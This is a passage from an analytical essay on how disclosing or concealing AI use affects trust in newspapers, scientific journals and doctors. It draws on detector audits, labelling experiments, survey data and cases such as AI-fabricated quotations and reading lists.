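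False alarms can explain little of the total. Pangram's makers put its error rate on human-written news at 0.001%, and an outside test found 0.08%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT existed, or 0.1%. Applied to all the news articles checked, that rate would mean only about 170 of the 17,059 flagged were mistakes. There is more room for doubt because a rival detector agreed with Pangram on only 78% of a sample of 500 articles attributed to AI, and two of the researchers work for Pangram's maker. But even if the rival were right every time, most of the flagged articles would remain.

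Even if false flags are too rare to affect the total much, they can matter a great deal to an individual reporter. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of articles written without AI, and its mistakes were independent, a reporter who wrote 200 such articles a year would have about an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year.

AI use was much rarer at large newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. That fits the disclosure rule, since a famous paper has more readers checking its work and more reputation to lose. A simpler possible explanation is that large papers have enough staff to do without AI. Even at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Much of that opinion writing came from guest contributors,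 so the editors may not have known about the AI.

Scientists disclose AI use even less often, at least according to *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025), which examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those policies allowed AI but required authors to declare it. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate was 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, and they estimate that about 40 papers used AI for every one that disclosed it.

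The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough. The method estimates AI use across a large group of papers and does not distinguish sentences that AI polished from sentences it invented, so some authors who disclosed nothing may not have used AI in a way their journal wanted declared. He and Bu also counted only disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections. Some journals ask for the statement just before the references or in a cover letter, where this search would have missed it.

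Fourie searched the full text of economics working papers and found far more disclosure. The disclosure rate rose from 0.5% in the first half of 2023 to 6% in the first half of 2025 and 21% between July and October 2026. Working papers and journal articles differ in other ways too, but the trend shows that disclosure habits can change. Even so, since 2022, only about one in eight papers whose prose resembled AI writing disclosed any use of AI.

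Fear of losing trust is only one reason authors don't disclose AI use. Many, He and Bu suggest, don't know the rules or can't tell how much help counts as AI use, while others worry that reviewers will doubt their originality. The pair describe such authors as cautious. Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, disagrees. "I would describe it as a lie," Glynn said of the failure to disclose, as Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. Glynn compares it to hiding a conflict of interest and wants journals to stop exempting "light editing", a category with no clear limits.

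Bans give people another reason to hide AI use. A reporter whose employer forbids AI cannot disclose it without admitting to breaking the rules, and may lose their job for it. An outlet may also not know that something it published was written by AI. Tobitt (2026) describes one example in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist, and the editors grew suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match the byline.

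### What exposure does to trust

Long's experiment on health messages is the most direct test of how being found to have used AI compares with disclosing it. In December 2024, American participants saw four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on topics such as antibiotics and skin cancer. Some posts carried a label saying that AI had generated or edited them, some denied any AI use and some did not mention it. A final group saw posts that did not mention AI, then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to say so. All the posts were ordinary CDC material that, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI, so their quality was the same throughout.

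Trust in the CDC differed by only 0.01 points on a 7-point scale between participants who saw the label from the start and those who saw no disclosure. Those who learned about the AI use afterwards trusted the CDC 0.51 points less, or about 0.36 standard deviations. If a real agency faced the same two losses of trust and cared only about trust in itself, it would do better to disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above 2%.

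An agency that mainly wants people to believe its posts has a reason to conceal its use of AI, though concealment puts the agency itself at risk. The label lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points. The 17% loss of information that Long reports is a 17% fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Since participants got about 79% of the answers right, the loss is roughly three percentage points. Learning about the AI later could not affect these results, because participants rated each post and answered questions about it before they heard about the AI.

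The 0.51-point drop probably overstates the damage when an institution's undisclosed AI use is found. Participants read about a deliberate decision to hide AI use and rated the CDC straight afterwards. The evidence that early disclosure protects an institution is also weaker than it looks. Long reports separate results for early and late disclosure on trustworthiness, but only a combined result for perceived expertise, which fell by 0.19 points. Participants also did not see the CDC as clearly more transparent when it disclosed early than when it said nothing.

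*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports similar preliminary results from a second experiment, which used news articles and 997 participants. An AI byline at the start had no significant effect on credibility, but revealing concealed AI use later lowered the credibility of both the article and its source.

Real exposures are messier than these experiments because they usually begin with an error. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books they never wrote. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reported that the writer admitted using AI for part of it. According to Fox News, the chief executive of the paper's owner said that the writer was a freelancer for a partner company and that the newsroom had not reviewed the list before printing it.

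The technology site Ars Technica responded more severely when its AI use was exposed in February 2026. It had published an article with quotations made up by an AI tool. Two days later the editors replaced the article with a retraction, *Editor's Note* (2026), in which they apologised for "a serious failure of our standards" and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site then fired the reporter, who covered AI, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

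Readers in both cases learned that the outlet had published falsehoods and that it had used AI, so either could have caused any loss of trust. In a clearer case, Tobitt reports that the Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, which the site's policy forbade. But these accounts describe what the outlets did, not how far their readers' trust fell.

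AI use is usually discovered through errors, so careless users are more likely to be exposed than careful ones. Careful users have a low *q* and therefore gain the most from not disclosing. The public may then hear mainly about invented books and quotations, while good AI-assisted work passes as purely human. If so, concealment helps keep the disclosure penalty high, because people rarely hear about AI being used well.

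### When one exposure hurts a whole profession

Readers who cannot judge each newspaper separately may judge newspapers as a group. Economists call the result a collective reputation. Trust in one newspaper depends partly on how the others have behaved, so when one is exposed, trust in all of them can fall. The Sun-Times staff had not written the list, but they seem to have worried about something like this. Their union protested that members "go to great lengths to build trust" and were horrified by the list, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025).

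When institutions share a reputation, each has too much incentive to conceal its AI use, because exposure also harms the others. The invented newspaper described earlier loses 1.2 points if somebody exposes it. If 20 other newspapers then lose 0.05 points each, the total loss is 2.2 points, and concealment benefits newspapers as a whole only when the chance of exposure is below about 0.23. The newspaper considers only its own loss, so it conceals up to a chance of 0.42. Between those two figures, concealment benefits that newspaper but harms newspapers as a whole.

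The experiments on exposure described here do not measure this spillover. Long asked participants about the CDC but not about other health agencies, and Schilke and Reimann studied trust in the people and firms that had used AI. Researchers could test for spillover directly by telling a random half of readers about the Ars Technica case and then asking all of them how much they trust a different technology site. Readers told about the case might trust the second site less because they now suspect technology sites in general, or more because it compares well with Ars Technica.

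## News and the reader's view of AI-made journalism

Few readers are comfortable with AI-made news, even when no outlet has tried to hide it. In August and September 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries (Argentina, Australia, Japan, the United States and five in Europe) for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026) reports that, on average, 12% said they were comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and 19% with AI-produced news that had some human oversight. An online summary of the survey, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), puts comfort with human-made news at 67%.

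People seem to want humans to do more than check AI's work at the end. In the 2025 survey, according to the trade publication MediaPost, 21% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with a human in the loop, 43% with news made by a human lead with AI's help, and 62% with news made entirely by humans.

*Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports that comfort with AI-made news has stayed at 12% since 2024. Comfort with human-made news rose from 58% to 67%, so the gap widened from 46 points to 55. Some of that rise may come from a change in the countries surveyed, since only six of the nine took part in all three years.

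In those six countries, the share of people using tools such as ChatGPT every week rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Felix Simon, who co-wrote the report, adds that 24% of people across the nine countries had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week (Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Comfort stayed flat as use grew, which is weak evidence against Schilke and Reimann's suggestion that the disclosure penalty may shrink as AI becomes routine. The evidence is weak because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may not think that reporters should use one.

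Some of the discomfort may be with news organisations rather than with AI. People in the same survey were optimistic about how scientists and healthcare would use AI, but pessimistic about how governments, politicians and the news media would use it. fg-zettelkasten's summary attributes this pessimism to a belief that those institutions are dishonest.

### Why AI does not explain the fall in trust in news

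Trust in news was falling while AI spread. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report*, and in 2026 only 37% said they trusted the news. That is the lowest share since the institute began measuring trust in 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

The timing alone shows little about AI's role, because the decline in trust began before ChatGPT. *Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) described trust in news as low and declining in many places, citing research from 2018 and 2019. The decline is also uneven, with trust falling in 29 of the 48 markets and holding steady or rising in the other 19. Anyone who blames AI would need to show that newsrooms in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, where trust fell most, had adopted it faster than newsrooms elsewhere, or at least that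 readers there had heard more about it.

People also have other complaints about the news. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that in the 26 countries where the survey asked about influence on the news, 70% said media owners had too much, 70% said politicians did and 59% said advertisers did. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes audiences reacting to political and economic turmoil as well as to technology.

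AI may still have contributed. Newspapers rarely disclose their use of it, as the audit of American papers showed, but readers can still suspect it. In a YouGov survey, 26% of people said they had read a news article that they believed was at least partly written by AI. Experiments can separate the effect of that suspicion from the effects of other events in the same years, which surveys that track national averages can't do.

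### The first experiments

In 2023 Toff and Simon tested AI labels on articles that AI had actually written. They recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each one of three stories: the release of the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The start-up HeyWire AI had produced all three with a system it advertises as fully autonomous. The byline named an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a label disclosing that the outlet had used AI to generate the story.

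Readers who didn't see the label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 out of 10, while those who did rated it at 5.5. This drop of about 0.17 s.d. is much smaller than the 0.46 s.d. drop for Schilke and Reimann's dismissal letter. The label made no clear difference to how accurate or fair readers thought the article was.

A drop of that size would barely lower trust in news as a whole. If 24% of people see an AI label in a given week, and each of them trusts the outlet 0.4 points less, average trust across everyone falls by about 0.1 points out of 10.

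The true effect may be somewhat larger than Toff and Simon measured, because some readers in the comparison group were apparently thinking about AI too. Among those who saw no label and left a comment, 18.6% mentioned AI. Toff and Simon suggest that AI was on many Prolific users' minds, and a byline like "Intelligent Press" probably also brought it to mind.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested single headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made readers think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false, so readers did not equate "AI-generated" with "untrue".

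The second experiment varied the explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. Altay and Gilardi concluded that readers rated the headlines lower because they assumed AI had written everything without human supervision. If a reporter uses a chatbot to tidy some sentences and the outlet labels the story "AI" without explanation, the outlet may therefore lose trust because readers wrongly assume AI wrote the whole story.

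In Toff and Simon's experiment, readers who made the same assumption were right, since HeyWire's system worked without a journalist. The researchers did not test the assumption directly, but one of their results fits it. Some readers also saw a list of the news reports from which the AI had drawn its facts, which showed that someone had done some reporting. Among these readers, the label did little or no harm.

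Toff later ran two more experiments that complicate this explanation, working with Trusting News, an American organisation that helps newsrooms earn trust. Trusting News describes them in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. In the first, 3,995 people each read one of four stories from another invented outlet. Some saw a label disclosing that the outlet had used AI to transcribe interviews, analyse documents, or write a first draft that a person then edited.

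Using AI for transcription or document analysis lowered trust in the outlet by a small but statistically significant amount. Readers told that a reporter used AI to transcribe an interview have no reason to conclude that no human took part, so the assumption that Altay and Gilardi identified cannot be the whole explanation. Using AI for drafting also lowered trust, but not by a statistically significant amount, although most people would expect it to do the most damage. The order of the three may be chance, because each use was tested on only a fraction of the participants.

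AI had helped draft all four stories. Readers had the most confidence in the outlet when they saw no label or a label falsely stating that it had used no AI.

### Ten newsrooms and their own readers

Paid participants reading an invented newspaper are a poor substitute for people reading their usual one, so between the two experiments Trusting News worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that already used AI regularly. Each newsroom wrote its own AI disclosures and put them on real stories, with a link to a survey. A journalist had reviewed the AI's work every time, and most of the disclosures mentioned this review.

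Of the readers who answered, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. Trusting News' newsletter about the study, *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, incorrectly calls the first group a majority. Still, more of these readers felt positive (47%) than negative (32%) about the information in the disclosures.

The 42% is weak evidence about ordinary readers, because the survey included only people who noticed the disclosure, read to the end of it and clicked. Suppose that 10,000 people read a labelled story, and the label lowers the trust of 420, raises the trust of 300 and makes no difference to the other 9,280. If a quarter of the people whose trust changed answer the survey, but only 0.75% of the rest do, the newsroom receives 105 answers saying "less likely" (42%), 75 saying "more likely" (30%) and about 70 saying neither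 (28%). Yet only about 4% of all readers lost any trust. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with the survey.

The respondents were unusual in other ways. About 92% were white, 80% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 30% thought news organisations should never use AI. Trusting News acknowledges that many probably felt more strongly about AI than the average reader.

The question is also a problem because it asked people how the label had changed their trust. To answer, they had to guess what they would have thought without the label, which the experiments don't require. Someone who dislikes AI may also answer "less likely" as a way of objecting.

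The survey is still useful as a warning to editors. Its respondents were readers of real outlets, and a few hundred angry subscribers can matter to a small newsroom even if most readers never notice the label. But editors can't use it to estimate how many such readers there are.

### Trust in the article and trust in the outlet

The newsroom survey measured people's trust in the story, while both Trusting News experiments measured their trust in the organisation that published it. The studies' results differ depending on which kind of trust they measured.

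| Study | What readers saw | What they judged | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Single headlines | Accuracy of the headline | Lower |
| Toff and Simon | Full articles, invented outlet | Accuracy and fairness of the article | No clear change |
| Toff and Simon | Full articles, invented outlet | Trustworthiness of the outlet | 0.4 points lower out of 10 |
| Trusting News, first experiment | Full articles, invented outlet | Trustworthiness of the outlet | Slightly lower for two uses of AI out of three |
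| Trusting News, second experiment | Real articles, named outlets | Trustworthiness of the outlet | No statistically significant change |

For full articles, there is stronger evidence that an AI label hurts the outlet than that it hurts the article. Two experiments with about 5,500 people in total found that the label hurts the outlet. The clearest evidence that it hurts the article comes from headlines, where readers have only a dozen words and the label to go on. Readers of a full article can also judge it by its quotations and level of detail, so the label matters less. Consistent with this, Long's experiment with news articles found that an AI byline shown from the start had no significant effect on credibility.

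However, while Toff and Simon's experiment shows that the label lowered ratings of the outlet, it doesn't rule out a similar effect on ratings of the article. Accuracy ratings fell by about 0.05 s.d. If the two groups were roughly equal in size, the margin of error is about 0.1 s.d. in either direction, so the true fall could be as large as 0.15 s.d., nearly the same as the measured fall for the outlet.

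A larger gap in the evidence on outlets is that both experiments that found damage used fictional newspapers, so readers knew nothing about the paper beyond the one labelled article. In the second Trusting News experiment, 2,008 people read real articles from Swiss Info or USA TODAY with the outlet's name shown. A disclosure that AI had helped to write a summary lowered trust slightly, but not significantly, and a disclosure about translation made virtually no difference. Similarly, Long found that an early label on CDC posts lowered the credibility of the posts but not trust in the agency.

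The familiar names may have protected these outlets. Jim Egan, the *Digital News Report*'s lead author, says that people still largely trust the news providers they know best. But the second Trusting News experiment also changed several other things. Its uses of AI were milder, and its disclosures were all detailed and linked to the outlet's AI policy. About a quarter of participants also didn't notice the label, which would shrink any effect. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the difference came from the name.

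A newspaper is harmed more when readers doubt the outlet than when they doubt a single article, because doubting the outlet gives them less reason to believe anything it publishes, including reports produced without AI. Readers who doubt only one article can look up that story elsewhere.

### Which readers react most

In the newsroom survey, 31% of readers under 35 said the disclosure made them *much* less likely to trust the story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. Yet younger people use AI more, and people who used it at least weekly reacted better than average, with over 40% saying they were more likely to trust the story. The young readers who objected may mostly have been the ones who avoid AI. A newspaper survey about AI may also have attracted young people who were more irritated than most.

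The earlier experiments had different results for personal use of AI, which made no detectable difference in Schilke and Reimann's work but was associated with milder punishment in the emoji study. None of these studies randomly assigned people to use AI, so they cannot show that using it makes anyone more forgiving. People who like the technology may be more likely both to use it and to forgive its use.

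Findings on knowledge of AI are also mixed. Readers in the newsroom survey who called themselves knowledgeable about generative AI were more positive about the disclosures. The Reuters Institute instead tested people's knowledge with 52 true-or-false statements. Higher scorers were more aware of AI tools, but among equally aware people, they used and trusted AI slightly less. fg-zettelkasten attributes this to their knowing more about its limitations. Believing that one is well informed about AI may therefore have a different effect from actually being so, though the two surveys asked about different kinds of trust.

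The results on prior trust in news also seem to conflict. In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label had the largest negative effect among people who already trusted the news and no effect among those who did not trust it at all. In the first Trusting News experiment, the drop was also largest among the most trusting. In the newsroom survey, however, people who distrusted the news were the most likely to report that the disclosure had lowered their trust.

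The difference probably comes from how each study measured the change. Someone who gives every news outlet 1 out of 10 has almost no room to go lower, so an experiment that compares ratings will find little effect. The same person can still tick "much less likely to trust" in a survey. If so, disclosure annoys people who already distrust the news, but its more loyal readers are the ones whose trust an outlet could lose.

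Toff and Simon gave people a four-question quiz on how reporters and editors work, and the AI label lowered trust only among those who scored well. The later experiment found the same pattern, and a fuller explanation of the AI's role reassured these knowledgeable readers most. They presumably have a clearer idea of what a reporter does, and so of what might be missing when AI writes the story.

Toff and Simon found that the AI label did not raise the outlet's standing among the participants, about 41% of the total, who said they had little or no trust in the news. The researchers had expected that it would, and some people in the industry had hoped AI would win over sceptics. An editor at a German news site told an interviewer that some readers seemed to trust the "mechanical accuracy" of technology more than they trusted a fallible or ideological person, at least on certain topics. The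 researchers caution that Prolific's users are more educated and more liberal than Americans in general, so the study may have included too few of the people most hostile to the press, who might have welcomed AI, to detect an effect.

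## Medicine and the patient's view of a doctor who uses AI

The public is more optimistic about AI in healthcare than in news, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. But people think less of a doctor who uses it, at least when they know little else about the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group's advertisement did not mention AI, while the others stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor on 5-point scales.

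| Use of AI in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every use of AI lowered every rating, by between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations, which Reis and colleagues call relatively small. Willingness to book an appointment fell the most. Ratings of trustworthiness fell by 6% or 7%, less than half the drops of 16% to 20% in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

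The purpose of the AI mattered little. Even a doctor who used it only for administration seemed less trustworthy and less empathic. People were somewhat more willing to book with this doctor than with those who used AI for other purposes, but none of the differences between the three uses was statistically significant.

An advertisement is a harsh test because it tells people little else about the doctor. The experiment also had no group that saw an advertisement promoting some other technology, such as a new scanner, so some of the drop may reflect dislike of doctors who advertise their equipment.

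### Saying nothing and saying "never"

Two of the same researchers helped run a follow-up in November 2025. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,030 US adults, who each saw advertisements for three family doctors. About half saw advertisements stating that the practice used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy, while the rest saw ones stating that it never did.

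Participants saw the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were less willing to book with these doctors, follow their treatment plans or recommend them to a friend, and more likely to want a second opinion. They also would not travel as far, wait as many days or pay as much for an appointment. The doctor's age, sex and race made no clear difference to these responses.

The published statistics imply a drop of about 0.56 s.d. in willingness to book in the follow-up, compared with about 0.4 s.d. for diagnosis or treatment in the first experiment. The two experiments compared AI use with different things, so the larger drop doesn't mean that attitudes to AI hardened in between. When an advertisement doesn't mention AI, people have to guess whether the doctor uses it. Anyone who assumes that most doctors now use AI may already have rated that doctor lower, which makes the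 measured penalty smaller. Reis and colleagues chose "never uses AI" as the comparison in the follow-up to remove this guesswork.

But doctors can also attract patients by saying they never use AI. The follow-up therefore measured the loss from admitting AI use plus any gain from saying they never use it, whereas a disclosure penalty is only the loss from admitting AI use compared with saying nothing about AI.

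An earlier experiment had separated the two. In June 2024, Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, asked 1,762 Americans to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, their intention to seek the doctor's help averaged:

- 0.63 if the doctor did not use AI at all
- 0.50 if the description did not mention AI
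- 0.34 if the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" to a moderate extent
- 0.30 if the doctor used it extensively

The gap between no use and moderate use is 0.29, of which 0.16 is the disclosure penalty and 0.13 is the reward for renouncing AI. If the 2026 follow-up's gap of 0.56 s.d. split the same way, its disclosure penalty would be about 0.31 s.d., no larger than in the first experiment.

Chen and Cui's main analysis also pools the doctor who didn't mention AI with the one who renounced it, giving a gap of about 0.25 between doctors without and with AI. The gap is about 0.18 when the doctor who uses AI is compared only with the one who didn't mention it.

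Doctors benefit from saying they don't use AI, whereas in Long's study of public health posts, an explicit denial did not raise credibility. Patients may care more about who decides on their treatment than about who writes a social media post. However, most American physicians now use AI in their practices, so they could not honestly say they don't.

In Chen and Cui's data, the disclosure penalty of 0.16 is about 0.57 standard deviations, well above the results of the first advertisement experiment. The mention of ChatGPT may explain the larger penalty. Chen and Cui suggest that patients doubt the judgment of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot, but they did not test a purpose-built medical system.

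The researchers had preregistered a prediction that Republicans would object more than other people. Republicans did object, but no more than anyone else, and the aversion was also similar across ages and education levels.

The 2026 follow-up, by contrast, found that people under 45 reacted more strongly than older people on every measure except wanting a second opinion. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know AI better and are therefore more aware of its limits. They had not planned this analysis, and they advise caution until somebody confirms the result. Agreement among the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks because they overlap heavily. Someone who won't book with a doctor, for example, is unlikely to recommend that doctor. And because the follow-up did not include a doctor who said nothing about AI, younger people may have been favoring the doctor who never used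 AI more than penalizing the one who did.

Chen and Cui's results only partially support the idea that familiarity with AI increases doubt. The penalty was smallest among people who used AI most often. It seemed larger among those who said they knew a lot about AI, but that pattern was not statistically significant.

### Better messages with a worse label

The people in these experiments never saw any of the doctor's work, so they could react to the news that a doctor used AI but not to anything the AI had improved. The Duke study of patient messages measured both reactions.

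Cavalier and colleagues gave 1,455 people replies to three invented messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the others, and two doctors checked them and barely changed them. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had written the replies, so some people read a doctor's words under an AI label and others read the AI's words under a doctor's name.

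Averaged over all the labels, the AI's text scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on the 5-point scale. It scored 0.43 points higher for how cared for the patient felt. The disclosure penalty for satisfaction was only 0.09 points, averaged over both kinds of text. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had really written the reply, so the two effects simply add up:

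*S* = *S*<sub>0</sub> + 0.30*A* − 0.09*L*

Here *S*<sub>0</sub> is satisfaction with a doctor's unlabelled reply, *A* is 1 if AI wrote the text and 0 if a doctor did, and *L* is 1 if the reply carries an AI label and 0 if it carries none. A label naming the doctor scored 0.04 points above no label. The combinations then compare with a doctor's unlabelled reply as follows:

| | AI label | No label | Label naming the doctor |
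|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor's text** | −0.09 | 0 | +0.04 |
| **AI's text** | +0.21 | +0.30 | +0.34 |

A clinic that switches from doctors' replies to AI drafts and discloses this would come out 0.21 points ahead. Disclosure cancels less than a third of the gain from the better text. Even with the smallest gain (0.23 points) and the largest loss (0.17) within the margins of error, the clinic would still be slightly ahead.

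Satisfaction was highest when AI-written text carried a doctor's name, which is also the most misleading combination. But disclosing the AI lowered satisfaction by only 0.09 points compared with saying nothing, so a clinic that hides it gains little and risks being found out.

Adding the two effects assumes that they are independent, and Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to show otherwise. They had expected people to mind the label more on a message about cancer than on one about a refill, but found no significant difference there either.

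Patients can also be satisfied with advice that is wrong, partly because the AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Doctors had checked the advice in this study, but patients might be just as satisfied with a fluent mistake that a busy doctor had missed. The replies date from 2023, and models are far stronger now, so the gain from the text may have grown. It is harder to guess whether the loss from the label has changed.

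### What other clinicians think

Patients might object to AI because they don't understand how doctors use it. Clinicians do understand, and in one experiment they were harsher. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to judge a doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. They rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7:

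| The doctor's use of generative AI | Clinical skill |
|---|---|
| None | 5.93 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.79 |

Relying on AI for the decision lowered the rating by about 1.5 standard deviations, several times the drop seen among people shown the advertisements. Using AI only as a check lowered it by about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern.

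These clinicians rated AI slightly above the middle of the scale for making clinical assessments more accurate, and rated a version customised for their own institution higher still. Doubts about accuracy therefore can't fully explain the result, just as they couldn't in Schilke and Reimann's work. Yang and colleagues suggest that observers credit the tool for a good decision and so give the doctor less credit.

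That may be a fair inference, because the clinicians were rating the doctor's skill rather than the patient's treatment, and a doctor who lets AI decide hasn't shown that they could have decided alone. Patients mostly want the right drug, so a low opinion of the doctor's unaided skill might matter less to them. But colleagues' opinion matters to the doctor, because patients often choose specialists on another doctor's recommendation. A doctor who fears losing referrals has a reason to hide AI use from colleagues as well as from patients.

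The size of the drop is uncertain because the participants may have had stronger views than most people. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 people, and another 123 began the survey without finishing it. The experiment also varied only how far the doctor relied on AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of when the doctor receives the AI's help, and *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* covers official approval and certification.

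### The patient's own doctor

Patients sound much more relaxed about AI when they talk about a doctor they already have. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online focus groups with 42 American patients about AI tools for heart care, such as a stethoscope that classifies murmurs. Participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with technology. One participant attributed the lack of concern to "the trust that has been built up over the years".

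Two-thirds of the patients thought it important that their care team tell them about every use of AI. The patients expected to hear about it from someone they trusted.

A simple calculation shows how a long relationship could protect a doctor. Suppose a patient's opinion is the average of *n* equally important pieces of evidence, and the news about AI is one more. If the news alone would suggest a rating *g* points below the patient's current opinion, then that opinion falls by

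*g* / (*n* + 1)

If *g* is 1 point, someone who has seen only an advertisement has one piece of evidence, so their opinion falls by half a point. A patient who has seen the doctor 19 times lowers theirs by only 0.05 points, which most experiments would miss. Both dislike AI equally, but the patient's opinion falls less because they know far more about the doctor.

Real patients don't weigh evidence so neatly. Nineteen good visits are evidence about how the doctor worked at the time, and a patient may feel they count for less if the doctor has since started using AI for part of the job. If the doctor was using AI all along, the same visits are evidence that the AI works well.

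The focus groups may also differ from the experiments for reasons other than relationships. Participants were predicting how they would feel, and people who like their doctor may not want to sound disloyal. The discussions took place in October and November 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and were about heart-monitoring tools rather than ones that generate text.

An older Dutch experiment suggests that the kind of AI could matter. Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues surveyed 398 members of a hospital's patient panel in 2019 for *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (2024). Participants imagined either having arthritis or being the parent of a newborn who might have sepsis, and read a doctor's recommendation made with or without a computer system that predicts illness. Although the doctor was a stranger, the system caused no significant fall in trust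 overall. But in the sepsis case, women rated the doctor's competence and integrity lower when the doctor used the system. Each group had only about 100 people, so the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those in the advertisement studies.

In more recent interviews, some patients extended their trust in a doctor to AI, but others did not. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 men with prostate cancer in Liège, Belgium. One compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools doesn't interest the customer. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The men wanted a doctor to remain responsible for any decision, and they found a doctor's mistakes easier to accept than an AI's.

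In the same researchers' survey of 51 patients, 86% agreed that healthcare institutions provide the best quality of care and 71% agreed that AI can improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer. Only 45% wanted AI tools for their own diagnosis, and another 45% were unsure. Those who were unsure or unwilling worried most about losing human contact. High trust in a hospital therefore doesn't guarantee that patients will welcome its AI, though that trust may stop them from thinking worse of the hospital.

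### After real visits

The best evidence about real patients comes from AI scribes, tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. At Stanford, clinicians had to tell patients about the recording before they turned the scribe on, and patients could refuse. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) analysed surveys from 2,202 patients after visits that used a scribe in 2025. About 70% found the scribe helpful, and 74% wanted the same clinician to use it again, while 19% did not.

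These figures probably overstate patients' approval of the scribe. The survey excluded patients who refused the scribe, and its response rate is unknown. Most respondents were aged 70 or over. The survey also did not measure trust, and a patient can find a tool helpful while trusting the doctor a little less.

Patients rarely refuse AI scribes. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation by Tierney and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics notified them in a standard way. Yet nearly a fifth of Stanford's respondents would rather not have the scribe next time. Refusing means contradicting a doctor face to face while seeking help, so many patients who accept the scribe may still be mildly uncomfortable with it.

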